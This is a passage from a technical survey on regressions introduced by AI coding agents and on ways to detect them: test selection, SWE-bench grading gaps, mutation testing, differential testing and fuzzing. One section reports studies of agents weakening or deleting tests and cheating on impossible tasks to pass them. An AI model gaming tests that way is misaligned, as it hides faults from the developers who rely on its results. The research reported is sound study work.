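Calling `look_up("user", 99)` runs `find_user`, but that name appears nowhere in the file. In an ordinary method call such as `store.save(order)`, the method could belong to any class that has a `save` method, unless an annotation gives the type of `store`. Python code can also replace a function with another at run time, as many tests do.

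Tools differ in how many references they find. Xu counted 15 references to one function in the requests library. Pyright found 14, while Jedi, an older Python analysis library, found 5. A graph built with Jedi could therefore lack most of the edges leading to such a function.

A tool can fill some of these gaps by recording which code runs during the tests. If a test calls `look_up("user", 99)`, the record shows that `find_user` ran. The record doesn't include calls that no test makes.

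### Planning edits along the graph

Bairi and colleagues built CodePlan to carry a change through a project by following its dependency graph. After each edit, CodePlan compares the old and new code to determine which neighbours in the graph to visit. If a method's signature changed, it visits the callers and any related methods in parent classes and subclasses. If a field changed, it visits the constructors and the code that uses the field. If just a method's body changed, it visits the callers only when the edit affects an object they can access.

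CodePlan sends each of these places to GPT-4, along with the earlier edits and the reason the place may need to change. The model can edit the code or leave it unchanged. Each edit can add more places to the plan. When none are left, CodePlan runs the build or the type checker, and any errors start another round.

In five of the six projects, CodePlan's result passed this check and matched the developers' intended edits. The version that only followed error messages did so in none. In the C# project where that version reached 82 of the 151 blocks, CodePlan reached all of them. But this tested whether CodePlan found the right places, and the check did not run the projects' tests. CodePlan would probably not have helped with `find_user` either. That edit changes only the body and modifies no object that the callers hold, so the rule, taken literally, would skip both callers.

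Later coding agents mostly let the model search the text and decide where to look next, instead of following a fixed plan. Lin and colleagues compared Codex, which works this way, with LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code. In 83.2% of 274 tasks, Codex's top five predictions included every function that needed fixing, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. Stengg and colleagues describe RIPPLE, a 2026 system that predicts which methods a change will affect. It uses GPT-4o to plan the change and then choose among methods linked to it. On a smaller set of commits, RIPPLE found 36% of the affected methods, and 28% of its predictions were correct.

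### Choosing which tests to run

A large project's full test suite can take too long to run after every edit. *Regression test selection* means rerunning only the tests that an edit might affect. Under the usual standard, given in *Synapse* (2026), a selection is *safe* if it includes every test whose outcome the edit can affect. In a deterministic program, a test that never reaches the changed code must behave as it did before, so it is safe to leave out. That reasoning fails if a test depends on timing, random numbers or data that another test left behind.

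One way to select tests is to record which code each test runs, then rerun only the tests that ran code that has since changed. The Python tool pytest-testmon does this. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it while an agent was making code faster, and it cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. The reduction depends on the project. Stengg and colleagues report that changes to the program Daikon affected an average of 52% of its unit tests, as measured by Chianti, an early Java tool.

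In the running example, this method would select `test_month_end` because the test runs `find_user`. The test could reveal the missing invoice only if its data included a customer without a user account.

Many coding agents don't analyse dependencies when they choose tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most systems ask the language model which tests look relevant. Agentless, for example, rejects a patch if it breaks a test that the model selected. The model may leave out the one test that would have failed, or pick an irrelevant test and so reject a good patch. The survey adds that the available analysis tools for Python are still unsafe, whereas Deng and colleagues describe pytest-testmon as missing no regressions. The survey's view is the safer assumption, because so much of a Python program's behaviour depends on things other than its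 code, such as data files and timing.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its tool, TestPrune, must choose tests before a patch exists, so it asks a model which functions the issue probably involves and which test files might cover them. It then runs those tests, records which lines they reach, and keeps a small set that covers as much of the suspect code as possible. The set is on average more than 1,000 times smaller than the full suite. It reaches only 71% of the faulty lines that the full suite reaches, so it is far from safe, but it still helped three repair systems solve 8.0% to 12.9% more tasks in relative terms. The paper's figures for solved tasks don't show how many regressions the tests prevented.

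### A test map for the agent

TDAD, the tool from the trial by Alonso and colleagues described earlier, gives the agent a ready-made list of tests for each source file. It first builds a graph of a Python project whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. Each edge records that a file contains a function or class, a function calls another, a file imports another, a class inherits from another, or a test exercises some code.

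TDAD creates most of its edges from tests to code by matching names. For example, it links `test_users.py` to `users.py`. If no source file has the matching name, it shortens the test file's name until it finds a match. If several files match, it prefers the one in the nearest directory.

Given a list of changed files, TDAD looks for affected tests in four ways and gives each a weight *w*. It also assigns each link a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The score is:

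score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

| How TDAD links the test to the changed code | Weight *w* | Confidence *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: the test exercises the changed code | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Coverage: the test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Transitive: one to three calls lead to the changed code | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Imports: the test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

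Suppose a test of `send_invoices` reaches `find_user` through one call, and the test file also imports `users.py`. The call gives a score of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658, and the import gives 0.485. TDAD keeps the higher score, which puts the test in the middle of three priority tiers (0.5 to 0.8). By default, TDAD selects at most 50 tests.

With these published values, the formula mostly just ranks the four kinds of link. Alonso and colleagues chose the values by judgement, then adjusted them by trial and error. "Coverage" here means a link between files in the graph. TDAD does not record which code the tests run, so it misses what other static tools miss in Python.

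The agent gets 20 lines of instructions and a text file called `test_map.txt`, which lists the related test files for each source file. It doesn't see the system that produces this map. The instructions tell it to fix the bug, search the map for the files it changed, run the tests listed there and fix any failures.

### Testing the TDAD result

Alonso and colleagues tried three set-ups on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: the ordinary prompt, the prompt with general instructions to write tests before the code, and the prompt with both those instructions and the map. The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, quantized to 4 bits, meaning its numbers were stored at low precision so that it would fit on consumer hardware.

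| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Instance-level regression rate | 30.2% | about a third | about a third |
| Patches that failed every pass-to-pass test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

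Alonso and colleagues conclude that the map reduces regressions by 70%. They also conclude that telling a small model how to work does harm if it isn't told which tests to check. They suggest that the longer instructions took up space the model needed for code and encouraged it to attempt larger changes.

The instance-level rate doesn't support the first conclusion. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures, and one of those tasks had fewer failures only because the model with the map submitted no patch.

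The apparent harm from test-first instructions is also concentrated in a few tasks. Three Django tasks, in which every pass-to-pass test failed, account for 603 of the 799 failures. With the ordinary prompt, the model submitted no patch for two of the three, so it could not break anything there.

The paper lists five tasks with severe regressions, including all of those just mentioned. Leaving these five out of every set-up changes the comparison:

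| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, without the five tasks | 156 of 8,491 | 112 of 7,035 | 143 of 8,214 |
| Test-level regression rate | 1.84% | 1.59% | 1.74% |

The three rates are now almost the same, and the test-first instructions have the lowest. Removing the worst cases after the fact tends to make any set-ups look more alike, and breaking a whole test suite is a serious failure. Still, the published difference depends on how often the model did that, and three cases against one, or five against three, could easily be chance, especially since the paper reports no significance tests.

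When a whole suite fails together, the cause is often one basic mistake, such as a file that Python can no longer import. The paper doesn't report what caused these failures. If they came from mistakes of this kind, almost any test would have exposed the problem, and the map's ranking would matter less than getting the model to run a test at all.

The paper is also unclear about which version of TDAD the trial used. It includes the text file in the trial's set-up, but elsewhere describes the file as a product of later tuning.

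### Evidence from other models

In a second trial, Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD with a different small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. The model solved eight tasks with TDAD and six without it. It caused no regressions in either case, so this trial could not show whether the map prevents them.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the main trial with a stronger model. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that the two regression rates disagree. Their survey includes two small trials of test-first instructions with Claude Haiku 4.5. The number of tasks solved rose from three to four out of 14 (21.4% to 28.6%) in one trial and fell from eight to seven out of ten (80% to 70%) in the other. Neither trial measured regressions separately.

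The closest evidence from a stronger model comes from Deng and colleagues, who had GPT-5.1 speed up existing code without changing its behaviour. The agent could submit up to five versions of each patch, and the system reported how fast each one ran. In one set-up, the system also ran the tests selected by pytest-testmon and returned any failures. This raised the share of correct patches from 91.2% to 96.1% on the GSO benchmark, a difference of five tasks out of 102, and from 80% to 93% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, which has 100 tasks.

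The GSO result is more reliable because GSO checks patches with hidden tests. SWE-fficiency-Lite uses the project's own tests, and the agent may already have seen some of them fail. When the agent also received a report on where the program spent its time, the selected tests helped less, adding one correct patch on GSO and seven on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

These results suggest that feedback from existing tests helps a capable model avoid regressions. They don't show whether choosing the tests carefully contributed to this, because no set-up replaced the selected tests with the full suite or with the same number of randomly chosen tests.

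## What a passing test suite shows

Suppose an agent edits `find_user` and runs the project's whole test suite, and every pass-to-pass test still passes. The program then still gives the results those tests check, on the inputs they use. If the suite is thorough, that is strong evidence that the edit broke nothing. But the passing tests give no information about inputs that no test uses or results that no test checks.

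A passing result is reliable only if the test software reports it correctly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit called UTBoost, which corrected how SWE-bench's software parsed its test logs. That correction alone changed 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified patches.

### Running code without checking it

Here are three possible tests for the billing file. In each, a stand-in for `send_invoice` adds the customer and address to a list called `sent` instead of emailing an invoice.

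```python
# test_billing.py
def test_runs():
    send_invoices([with_account, without_account])

def test_account_holder():
    send_invoices([with_account])
    assert sent == [(with_account, "ana@example.com")]

def test_no_account():
    send_invoices([without_account])
    assert sent == [(without_account, "bills@example.com")]
```

After the agent's edit, `find_user` raises an exception for the customer without an account, and the catch-all handler skips that customer. `test_runs` still passes because it checks nothing. It now executes every line of `send_invoices`, including the handler, so a coverage report (a record of which lines the tests run) would show 100% for a function that no longer bills some customers. `test_account_holder` checks the result only for a customer who has an account, so it also passes, and only `test_no_account` fails.

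`test_no_account` would not catch the fault if it used a mock of `find_user` that always returned `None`, because the test would never run the new code. A mock is a stand-in for code that a function calls, and programmers often use one to keep a test fast and simple. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), which covers more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, finds that coding agents are more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests.

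In real projects, the existing tests often don't run any of the edited code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so a passing suite was little evidence about the edit.

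Tests that agents add don't necessarily fill the gap. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classifies 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and finds weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. A test without an explicit check can still catch a crash, but `test_runs` can't, because the handler in `send_invoices` catches the exception first.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect faults in the code they run. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a *mutant*, and reruns the tests. The mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

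mutation score = mutants that at least one test kills ÷ mutants that change the program's behaviour

This is how the three tests respond to three mutants of `send_invoices`, with the original `find_user` in place:

| Change to `send_invoices` | `test_runs` | `test_account_holder` | `test_no_account` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the call to `send_invoice` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Replace `customer.billing_email` with `None` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
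| Replace `continue` with `break` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

`test_runs` alone scores 0 out of 3, and the three tests together score 2 out of 3. One mutant survives because no test checks that the run continues to the next customer after an invoice fails. A mutant that replaces `continue` with `pass` isn't counted, because no code follows it in the loop and the behaviour stays the same. No tool can recognise every harmless mutant, so published scores depend partly on judgement.

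The agent's edit to `find_user` acts like a mutant too, and a suite containing only `test_runs` and `test_account_holder` lets it survive.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, runs agents' tests on deliberately broken code. The agents often covered a function thoroughly but checked its results too loosely, so their tests still passed on the broken version. They tested what a function should do but rarely what should stay unchanged. In one mailbox task, the reference tests delete messages and check that the mailbox shrinks from three messages to one. Those tests fail if the function does nothing, but the agent's tests still passed.

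Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, applied the method to SWE-bench Verified by making small changes to the developers' own fixes. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix still passed every test. A task counts even if only one altered fix passes, so the figure doesn't mean that 77% of accepted patches are wrong.

One of their examples resembles the `find_user` edit. An issue in Django, a Python web framework, required a change to the output of `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, takes that output and reverses the escaping before it processes web addresses. The developers changed both functions, but an agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old format. Trae's patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape()`.

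### Which tests SWE-bench runs

SWE-bench's grading also leaves out many of the project's existing tests. As Wang, Pradel and Liu explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), it runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request that fixed the issue. Those files contain the fail-to-pass tests and usually many pass-to-pass tests.

If the developers' pull request for the `find_user` issue had changed only `test_users.py`, the benchmark would not run `test_billing.py`. The agent's edit could then count as a solution even if the project already had `test_no_account`.

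In March 2025, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters using 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's grading. The patches came from the systems CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. They ran all the repository's test files on each patch and on the developers' fix, and looked for tests that passed with the fix but failed with the patch. They reran those tests 20 times on the developers' fix to exclude unreliable ones, and ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for trailing whitespace.

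Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, and all 68 were classed as regressions. The failure rate ranged from 7.2% to 8.4% across the three systems. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests in the files that SWE-bench runs, but a test in another file showed that the new encoding didn't work with Django's existing decoding function.

### Searching for differences with PatchDiff

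Running the full test suite finds only damage that an existing test can detect. To find more, the same researchers built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests to distinguish an agent's patch from the developers' fix.

PatchDiff first chooses which functions to test. It runs the project's tests and records each chain of calls from a test to a function that either patch modified. The first function in the chain outside the test files becomes a target. In the invented project, the chain `test_no_account` → `send_invoices` → `find_user` would make `send_invoices` a target, so the model would write tests for the billing run even though the agent edited only `users.py`. If no existing test called `send_invoices` directly, PatchDiff would not target it.

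PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains. For each target, the model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches, the relevant code and example chains. It writes ten test files and can try twice to repair tests that fail on both versions. PatchDiff then discards any test that enters the program through a function other than a target. It runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other.

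The tool found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed the full test suite. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so the researchers judged a sample of 77 by hand, using the issue, the tests and the developers' fix:

| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: breaks existing behaviour | 11 |
| Incorrect: fixes only part of the problem | 6 |
| Incorrect: makes an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
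| Incorrect: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches were therefore regressions. One was a patch for SymPy, a Python mathematics library that wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off. Ordinary points then worked, but SymPy also stopped rejecting points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

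Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of the patches that passed the benchmark were incorrect, which inflated the three systems' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts none of the 51 uncertain patches as incorrect, so the true share could be considerably higher. In those cases, the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the two versions differed. The projects' maintainers might have been able to settle some of these cases, but the researchers were not maintainers.

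Of the 77 differing patches, only 4 differed because the agent left out something the developers had changed. In 36, the agent had made the same change as the developers in a different way, and in 21 it had made an extra change. This is consistent with the evidence that agents miss files in large refactorings, since most SWE-bench Verified fixes involve a single file.

### Stronger tests and later benchmarks

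Researchers have since tried to close these gaps by adding tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first generated tests for code near the fix that the existing tests didn't run. It then had a model write wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

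That rejection rate depends heavily on what the new tests check. Adding tests can only reduce the number of accepted patches, and some of the rejected patches may be valid. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that the SWE-ABS researchers found new tests tied to details of the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. Li and colleagues added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, and the scores of the ten leading agents fell by only 4.2% to 9.0%.

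Newer benchmarks have changed the tasks more than the source of the tests. SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements and interfaces to each task description, which should leave fewer cases like the 51 uncertain ones. But it still takes its tests from the developers' pull requests, and Yu and colleagues found that about as large a share of its tasks needed stronger tests in a sample of 150. A harder benchmark therefore isn't necessarily better at detecting regressions.

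In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that models solved inconsistently and found more of the overly strict tests described earlier. Those tests reject good patches, which is a separate problem from failing to catch regressions.

### What maintainers rejected

Project maintainers can object to a patch for reasons that no test covers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests written by AI models. The pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

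The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without it.

The gap is not a regression rate. For each rejection, the maintainers gave one core reason:

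- *Code quality* covers verbose code or code that ignores the project's standards.
- *Breaks other code* means that the patch touches unrelated code and damages it.
- *Core functionality* means that the patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly or has bugs.

METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, concludes from METR's results that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. METR also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 was much weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models.

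The review could easily have missed regressions. The maintainers worked without continuous integration and knew that the patches had passed an automated grader. Each rejected patch was given only one core reason for rejection, even if it had several faults, and a regression within the code being fixed could be classified as a functional error instead. The models also could not respond to comments, which human contributors can normally do.

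### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or random numbers. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research attributing 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. An agent that mistakes such a failure for a regression may try to fix code that was fine.

Rerunning a flaky test doesn't always expose it. If the test fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it passes *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 reruns, that chance is 12% if the test fails one time in ten and 82% if it fails one time in a hundred. The 20 reruns in the PatchDiff study therefore removed most of the very unreliable tests but could have left some that rarely fail.

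An edit can also make a reliable test flaky. In the earlier ordering example, a test might fail only when the stock worker was fast. A team that reruns failed tests until they pass would dismiss the failure and merge a real regression.

Agents may add to the problem of flaky tests with the tests they write. According to *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), unpredictable values such as random numbers appeared in 5.2% of agents' tests and 3.1% of people's, and file access appeared in 4.4% of agents' tests and 3.5% of people's. Waits for background work were slightly more common in people's tests. These patterns make a test more likely to be flaky, but many tests that contain them are reliable.

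### When agents write or edit the tests

An agent's own tests can share the mistakes in its code, as described earlier, and agents often write them late. Goel and colleagues examined 5,439 agent patches that edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote none of the tests that remained in the patch until after its last necessary code edit. It wrote some of them beforehand in only 16.7%. The agents' tests still had some value, detecting 81 of 1,962 mutants (4.1%) that a strengthened set of benchmark tests had missed.

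A more serious problem arises when an agent changes an existing test. If an old test expects `find_user(99)` to return `None` and the request was to raise an exception instead, the agent should update that test. But if the agent deletes the check in `test_no_account`, it removes the evidence that some customers no longer get invoices. SWE-bench applies the developers' changes to the test files before grading, but in an ordinary project, continuous integration runs the pull request's version of the tests.

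Evidence from 2026 suggests that outright tampering is uncommon in ordinary tasks. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when tests and code change together in real pull requests, agents more often add tests, while people more often modify or delete existing ones. Those counts don't separate justified edits from harmful ones. *TensorBench* used language models to look for attempts to game its grading, including weakened or deleted tests. These models flagged at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. They flagged the other two agents more often, and *TensorBench* reports those agents' pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% as upper limits.

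Cheating is much more common when an agent can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Leading 2025 models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested six newer models on problems from this set, with instructions not to modify, delete or bypass tests. An agent could still cheat without touching the test file, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

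These results don't apply to ordinary maintenance, where most tests are correct. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far fewer test edits on problems that agents could solve honestly. It also argues that correcting a faulty test can be desirable, even when the instructions forbid it.

Running the original test files on an agent's finished code can reveal whether the agent weakened the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) applied this check to 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. They also removed 101 lines containing checks. The code never passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the originals.

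## Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

Differential testing takes its expected results from the old version of a program, so it can check cases for which nobody has written a test. It works even if the new version is a port to another language. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose some inputs.
2. Run both versions on each input, starting from the same data.
3. Remove details that change on every run, such as times and random numbers.
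4. Compare the outputs, exceptions and side effects.
5. Decide whether each remaining difference was intended.

### Comparing two billing runs

The two customers from the earlier tests, one with a user account and one without, are suitable inputs for the billing file. A script calls `send_invoices` on both, once with the old `users.py` and once with the new one. It saves each invoice to a folder so that the comparison doesn't email real customers.

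| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | `None` | `None` |
| Exception reaching the caller | No | No |
| Invoice to ana@example.com | Reference 7f3a, 09:14:02 | Reference c91e, 09:14:05 |
| Invoice to bills@example.com | Reference 02bd, 09:14:02 | Missing |

The references and times would differ even between two runs of the same version. The script can replace them with placeholders, or give both runs the same clock and random seed. The first invoice then matches, and the missing invoice is the only remaining difference.

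Comparing only return values and exceptions would have missed this, because the two versions differ only in a side effect. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) lists the side effects that can differ between versions: printed output, files, network and database activity, changes to arguments or stored state, cache writes, and log calls. The order of these effects also matters if other code can observe it.

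Removing too much detail can hide a real change. If the script deleted every date, it would miss an edit that moved the payment deadline. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) removes timestamps and similar details, then reruns each test on both versions and discards the test if either version's result varies. This avoids many false alarms but can discard evidence of an edit that made a reliable function unpredictable, such as the earlier change that let the stock worker run too soon.

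The last step depends on the request. The issue explains the new exception in `find_user`, but not the missing invoice.

### Tests that record current behaviour

A *characterization test* records what existing code does, whether or not that behaviour is right. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, demonstrates the method on a function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. He writes a test that expects `null`, which is only a dummy value, and runs it. The failure message shows what the function really returned, and he copies that value into the test. The same method works for the billing file:

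```python
send_invoices([with_account, without_account])

# first attempt, which should fail
assert sent is None

# replacement, using the value from the failure message
assert sent == [(with_account, "ana@example.com"),
                (without_account, "bills@example.com")]
```

If someone records this list before the agent's edit, the test fails afterwards and exposes the fault. If the agent records it after the edit, the list contains only one invoice, so the test passes despite the fault and would fail if someone fixed it.

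ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) explains why the first attempt should fail: programmers surprisingly often write a check that cannot fail. Copying in the actual value could introduce the same mistake, so the blog's author sometimes uses another method. He writes the check he believes is correct, watches it pass, then deliberately breaks the code to make sure the test fails. This is mutation testing by hand.

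These tests also preserve old bugs, which can be useful. Feathers once fixed what he thought was a bug, and users complained because they depended on it. But when the request is to fix a bug, a test that records it gets in the way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that checks copied from a faulty program can preserve the behaviour that needs to change, and gives the example of UnsatGuided, which added generated tests to an older repair system. The extra tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. For incomplete fixes, two cases improved and two got worse.

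### Generating inputs with a fuzzer

A fuzzer can automatically try thousands of inputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used one to check whether models preserve behaviour when they simplify code or make it faster. They gave each of six models 364 Python programs from three benchmarks, with a separate prompt for each kind of refactoring, and got 4,368 refactorings. The prompts told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely.

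The researchers removed refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, leaving 3,538. They ran each single function on 2,000 generated inputs and each small script on 1,000. GPT-4 had inferred the rules for which inputs were valid, and people had checked them. If the old and new versions gave different outputs for even one input, the researchers classified the refactoring as not equivalent.

| Benchmark | Average tests per program | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed every existing test |
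|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (functions) | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP (functions) | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS (scripts) | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 |

The share of refactorings that weren't equivalent to the original code ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202 (about 21%) passed every existing test. Those 202 made up 5.7% of all the refactorings analysed.

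These models are old, and they answered a single prompt without running the code. The programs are single functions or small scripts, so edits could not break other files. The 19% to 35% range is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents break a repository.

The result about tests may hold for longer. APPS has about seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, yet its tests missed a similar share of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may run the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tests.

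### How many differences do random inputs miss?

Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs reveals a change. If a tool chooses *n* inputs independently, the chance that it misses the change follows the same formula as the chance that a flaky test keeps passing:

P(miss) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one input in 1,000 reveals the change, 2,000 inputs miss it with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

| Inputs that reveal the change | Chance that 1,000 inputs miss it | Chance that 2,000 inputs miss it |
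|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 81.9% |

Some refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer counted as equivalent may therefore behave differently from the original code on rare inputs, especially those of the scripts, which were tested on only 1,000 inputs each. The calculation is only a guide because it treats the inputs as independent, and fuzzers often build new inputs from earlier ones.

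If the old and new versions match on 2,000 independent inputs, that rules out, with 95% confidence, a change in behavior that affects more than about one input in 670. A rarer change could still be present, because only a formal proof of equivalence covers every input.

The value of *p* also depends on how the tool generates inputs. If it generates user numbers at random, almost none will belong to a real account, and the first billing run will probably reveal the missing invoices. If it copies customers from test data in which everyone has an account, *p* is zero, and running more inputs won't reveal the problem.

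### Comparing outputs from current agents

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agent set-ups 213 vulnerabilities to fix in C and C++ projects. They used fuzzing to generate harmless inputs, then compared results such as decoded values and generated files between each agent's version and a version containing a manually checked fix. To avoid false alarms, they ran the checked version three times and dropped any input whose result varied.

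On average, the agents solved 45.3% of the tasks. Without the output comparison, that figure would have been 8.1 percentage points higher, because some patches passed the security checks and the project's tests but still gave wrong results. The researchers reviewed all 18 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that failed only the output comparison, and found that every one was wrong.

In one task, Claude Code rewrote a loop to stop a memory error in assimp, a library that reads 3D models. This removed the error but changed the number of faces the library returned for the model. In another task, a repair system called Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, a network analysis library, by deleting a block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

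An ordinary project has no already-checked fix to compare the new version with. The old version can be used instead, but then the intended changes also show up as differences. The choice of inputs still matters, since 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the underlying fault in place.

### Replaying real requests

Production traffic contains combinations of data that programmers may not anticipate and fuzzers may not generate. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a library that runs the old and new code in a live system in random order, compares their results, and returns the old code's result to the user. Manrubia, a programmer, used the library while restructuring email processing at HEY, a service that receives millions of emails a day. A mistake there could have marked large numbers of legitimate emails as spam.

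This works well for code that only calculates or looks something up. If someone wrapped `send_invoices` in the same way, customers with accounts would get two invoices, so the new version would have to send its invoices somewhere customers wouldn't receive them.

Live systems also produce many meaningless differences. *Diffy*, a tool from Twitter (now X), sends each request to three running copies of a service. One copy runs the new code and the other two run the old code. According to the project's page, differences between the two old copies show how much of this noise to expect.

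Suppose the tool replays 10,000 billing requests. The reference number differs on every request, both between the new and old versions and between the two old copies, so the tool can ignore it. The address differs between the new and old versions on 30 requests but never between the two old copies, so those 30 differences need an explanation. But if the edit also put the invoice times in the wrong time zone, the tool could miss the error because the times already differ between the two old copies on every request.

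A framework at Netflix also replays identical requests against two versions. Its developer reports in a talk description for QCon SF that filtering reduced the noise to effectively zero. But filtering can't add cases that were never recorded, such as a year-end billing run when the recording was made in June.

### Tests written for one change

A model can read a proposed change and write tests for it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes *hardening* tests, which protect the code against later regressions, from *catching* tests, which are meant to find bugs in the change itself. A test that catches a regression should pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

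To check that a feature works, *ADAPT* (2026) looks for tests with the opposite result, which fail before a pull request and pass after it. It filters out tests that pass on both versions. That rule alone can't distinguish a feature from a regression, because a test that expects `send_invoices` to skip customers without accounts also fails on the old billing code and passes on the new code. *ADAPT* therefore adds a manual review of whether the tests target a meaningful change.

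*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests to catch bugs in proposed changes that another tool has flagged as high risk. A model reads the code, title and summary of a change, infers its purpose and lists ways it could go wrong. The system adds each possible mistake to the old code, creating a mutant, and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. It then runs those tests on the proposed change.

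For the `find_user` edit, the model might notice the risk that a caller relies on `None`. It could then create a mutant that skips customers without accounts and write a test like `test_no_account`, which would fail on the agent's edit. If the model didn't think of that risk, the system could easily miss the fault.

Becker and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones. In this table, a "candidate" is any test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one, whether or not it found a bug.

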